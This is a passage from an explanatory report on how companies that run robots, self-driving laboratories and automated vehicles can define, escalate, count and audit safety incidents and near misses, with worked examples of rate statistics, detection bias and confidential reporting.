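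Two of their criteria suit machines well. The first is the combined severity of incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set period. The idea comes from the European Union's rules on digital resilience in finance, which require firms to aggregate related incidents with the same root cause. In their trial, this criterion caught harms that were each too small to escalate alone. The second covers near misses that reveal a failure other systems may share.

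A robot company could adapt these ideas by escalating any incident that caused serious harm, and any in which the credible worst harm was serious and no more than one barrier was left. The warehouse event meets the second condition. The company could also escalate a group of linked incidents if they show that the same fault affects several sites.

Some signals are ongoing conditions that never form a distinct event. For these, Gomez and colleagues propose "tolerance-based monitoring", in which an abnormal change in the rate triggers escalation. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way. If a robot's bumper normally touches bags and ankles 50 times a day, a sudden rise may mean that its planner has got worse. If the touches were independent, the daily count would typically vary by about 7 (the square root of 50), so 55 touches would be within normal variation and 80 would be a clear warning.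 Real touches cluster on busy days, so the company would need some months of data to learn what is normal.

### Rates and their traps

A count of safety incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how much the system was used. For self-driving laboratories, in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a "Safety Incident Rate", the number of safety incidents per hour of operation, sorted by severity. Its examples of safety-relevant incidents include overheating reactions, robot collisions, mix-ups of materials and lapses in biological containment. Laboratories can compare their rates only if they apply the same definition of an incident.

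*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026), which sets out a benchmark and an evaluation plan, measures the share of operations with at least one safety-constraint violation. An operation with 40 violations counts the same as an operation with one, so the plan also requires laboratories to report how long violations last. An operation must start and end at the same points for every method compared. Otherwise, a laboratory with violations in 10 of 200 operations could split each operation into five steps and cut its rate from 5% to 1%.

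Incident rates per hour can also mislead. A company that includes the time its robots spend parked will report a lower rate than one that counts only time in motion. For injury rates, hours spent moving near people are a better denominator than hours switched on.

A system with no recorded incidents may also have a higher incident rate than its record suggests. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). Setting that chance to 5% gives *λT* ≈ 3, so after 10,000 hours without an incident, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3 per 10,000 hours. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per 10,000 hours, a company would need about 30,000 hours without an incident. If its monitoring catches only 60% of incidents, it would need about 50,000 hours without a detected one.

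Better detection can make a safer fleet look worse:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 20 | 16 |
| Share detected | 60% | 90% |
| Recorded incidents | 12 | about 14 |

The true number fell by a fifth while the recorded number rose by a fifth. A manager who sees only the last row may cancel the new sensors.

To correct for this, the company has to estimate how many incidents it missed. One method compares two independent sources. Suppose automatic logs show 12 incidents, workers report 10, and 6 appear in both. The logs include 6 of the workers' 10, or 60%. If they include the same share of all incidents, the total is about 12 / 0.6 = 20. The estimate will be too low if both sources tend to record the same dramatic events. The company also has to match the two lists carefully, or it will count those 6 incidents twice.

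Another method is to publish a range. McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, screened over 15,000 records but had doctors review only about half in full. They found 247 cases of avoidable harm. That gave a rate of 2,241 per 100,000 patient-years if the other records contained no harm, and 3,412 if those records resembled a random sample. A robot company that reviews only some of its video could report the same kind of range.

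Comparisons with other companies' near misses need even more care. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* notes that researchers use different indicators and thresholds for a near crash, so the same driving data can produce different totals. One definition it lists includes braking at 1.5 m/s² if the car also accelerates sideways at 1 m/s², whereas California's hard-braking rule for test vehicles starts above 5 m/s².

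The definition of a crash matters too. *Crashing Left vs. Right* reports that a large study of ordinary drivers recorded 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near crashes, or about 1.6 near crashes per crash. The European Commission's dataset had nearly 4 per crash. The study of ordinary drivers counted any contact with an object as a crash, as well as any case in which a tyre left the road, which may partly explain its lower ratio.

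### Over-reporting, blame and missed warnings

Investigators spend more time on reviews when the definition is broad. Suppose reviewing one event costs $200 and an injury costs $500,000. The reviews pay for themselves if they prevent more than one injury per 2,500 events, which seems plausible for events in which a barrier failed near a person. Cost alone justifies excluding routine touches. If a robot's bumper touches something 50 times a day, reviewing every touch would cost about $3.65 million a year, and the reviews would have to prevent more than seven injuries a year by that one robot to pay for themselves.

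People may keep quiet if they could lose their job over a report. The supervisor in the warehouse pressed stop promptly but may still fear that someone will call the three-second delay a slow reaction. *Safe-SDL* recommends a culture in which laboratories treat near misses as chances to improve rather than occasions for blame. According to Gomez and colleagues, the international aviation standard Annex 13 requires near misses to be investigated without assigning blame.

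American pilots and air traffic controllers can report confidentially to NASA, which is not their regulator. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, though not for accidents or crimes. A similar body could collect reports from robot operators and remote drivers. Voluntary reports can reveal a hazard but not how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many people did not report it.

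Confidentiality should protect the person who reports, not the company. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because early signs of danger are visible almost exclusively to AI developers, who have the least institutional incentive to report them. A company could therefore be required to report the late stop command without naming the supervisor.

When a count affects bonuses, contracts or permits, people will be tempted to improve the number without making the machine safer. California dropped disengagement reports partly because totals could penalise cautious companies. A company can lower its incident count by calling a barrier administrative, assuming that the aisle was empty, or merging six exposures into one. An auditor can check for this by reclassifying a random sample of maintenance faults and excluded events without seeing the company's answers. A site that reports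 injuries but hardly any near misses also deserves a visit, since it is probably missing warnings.
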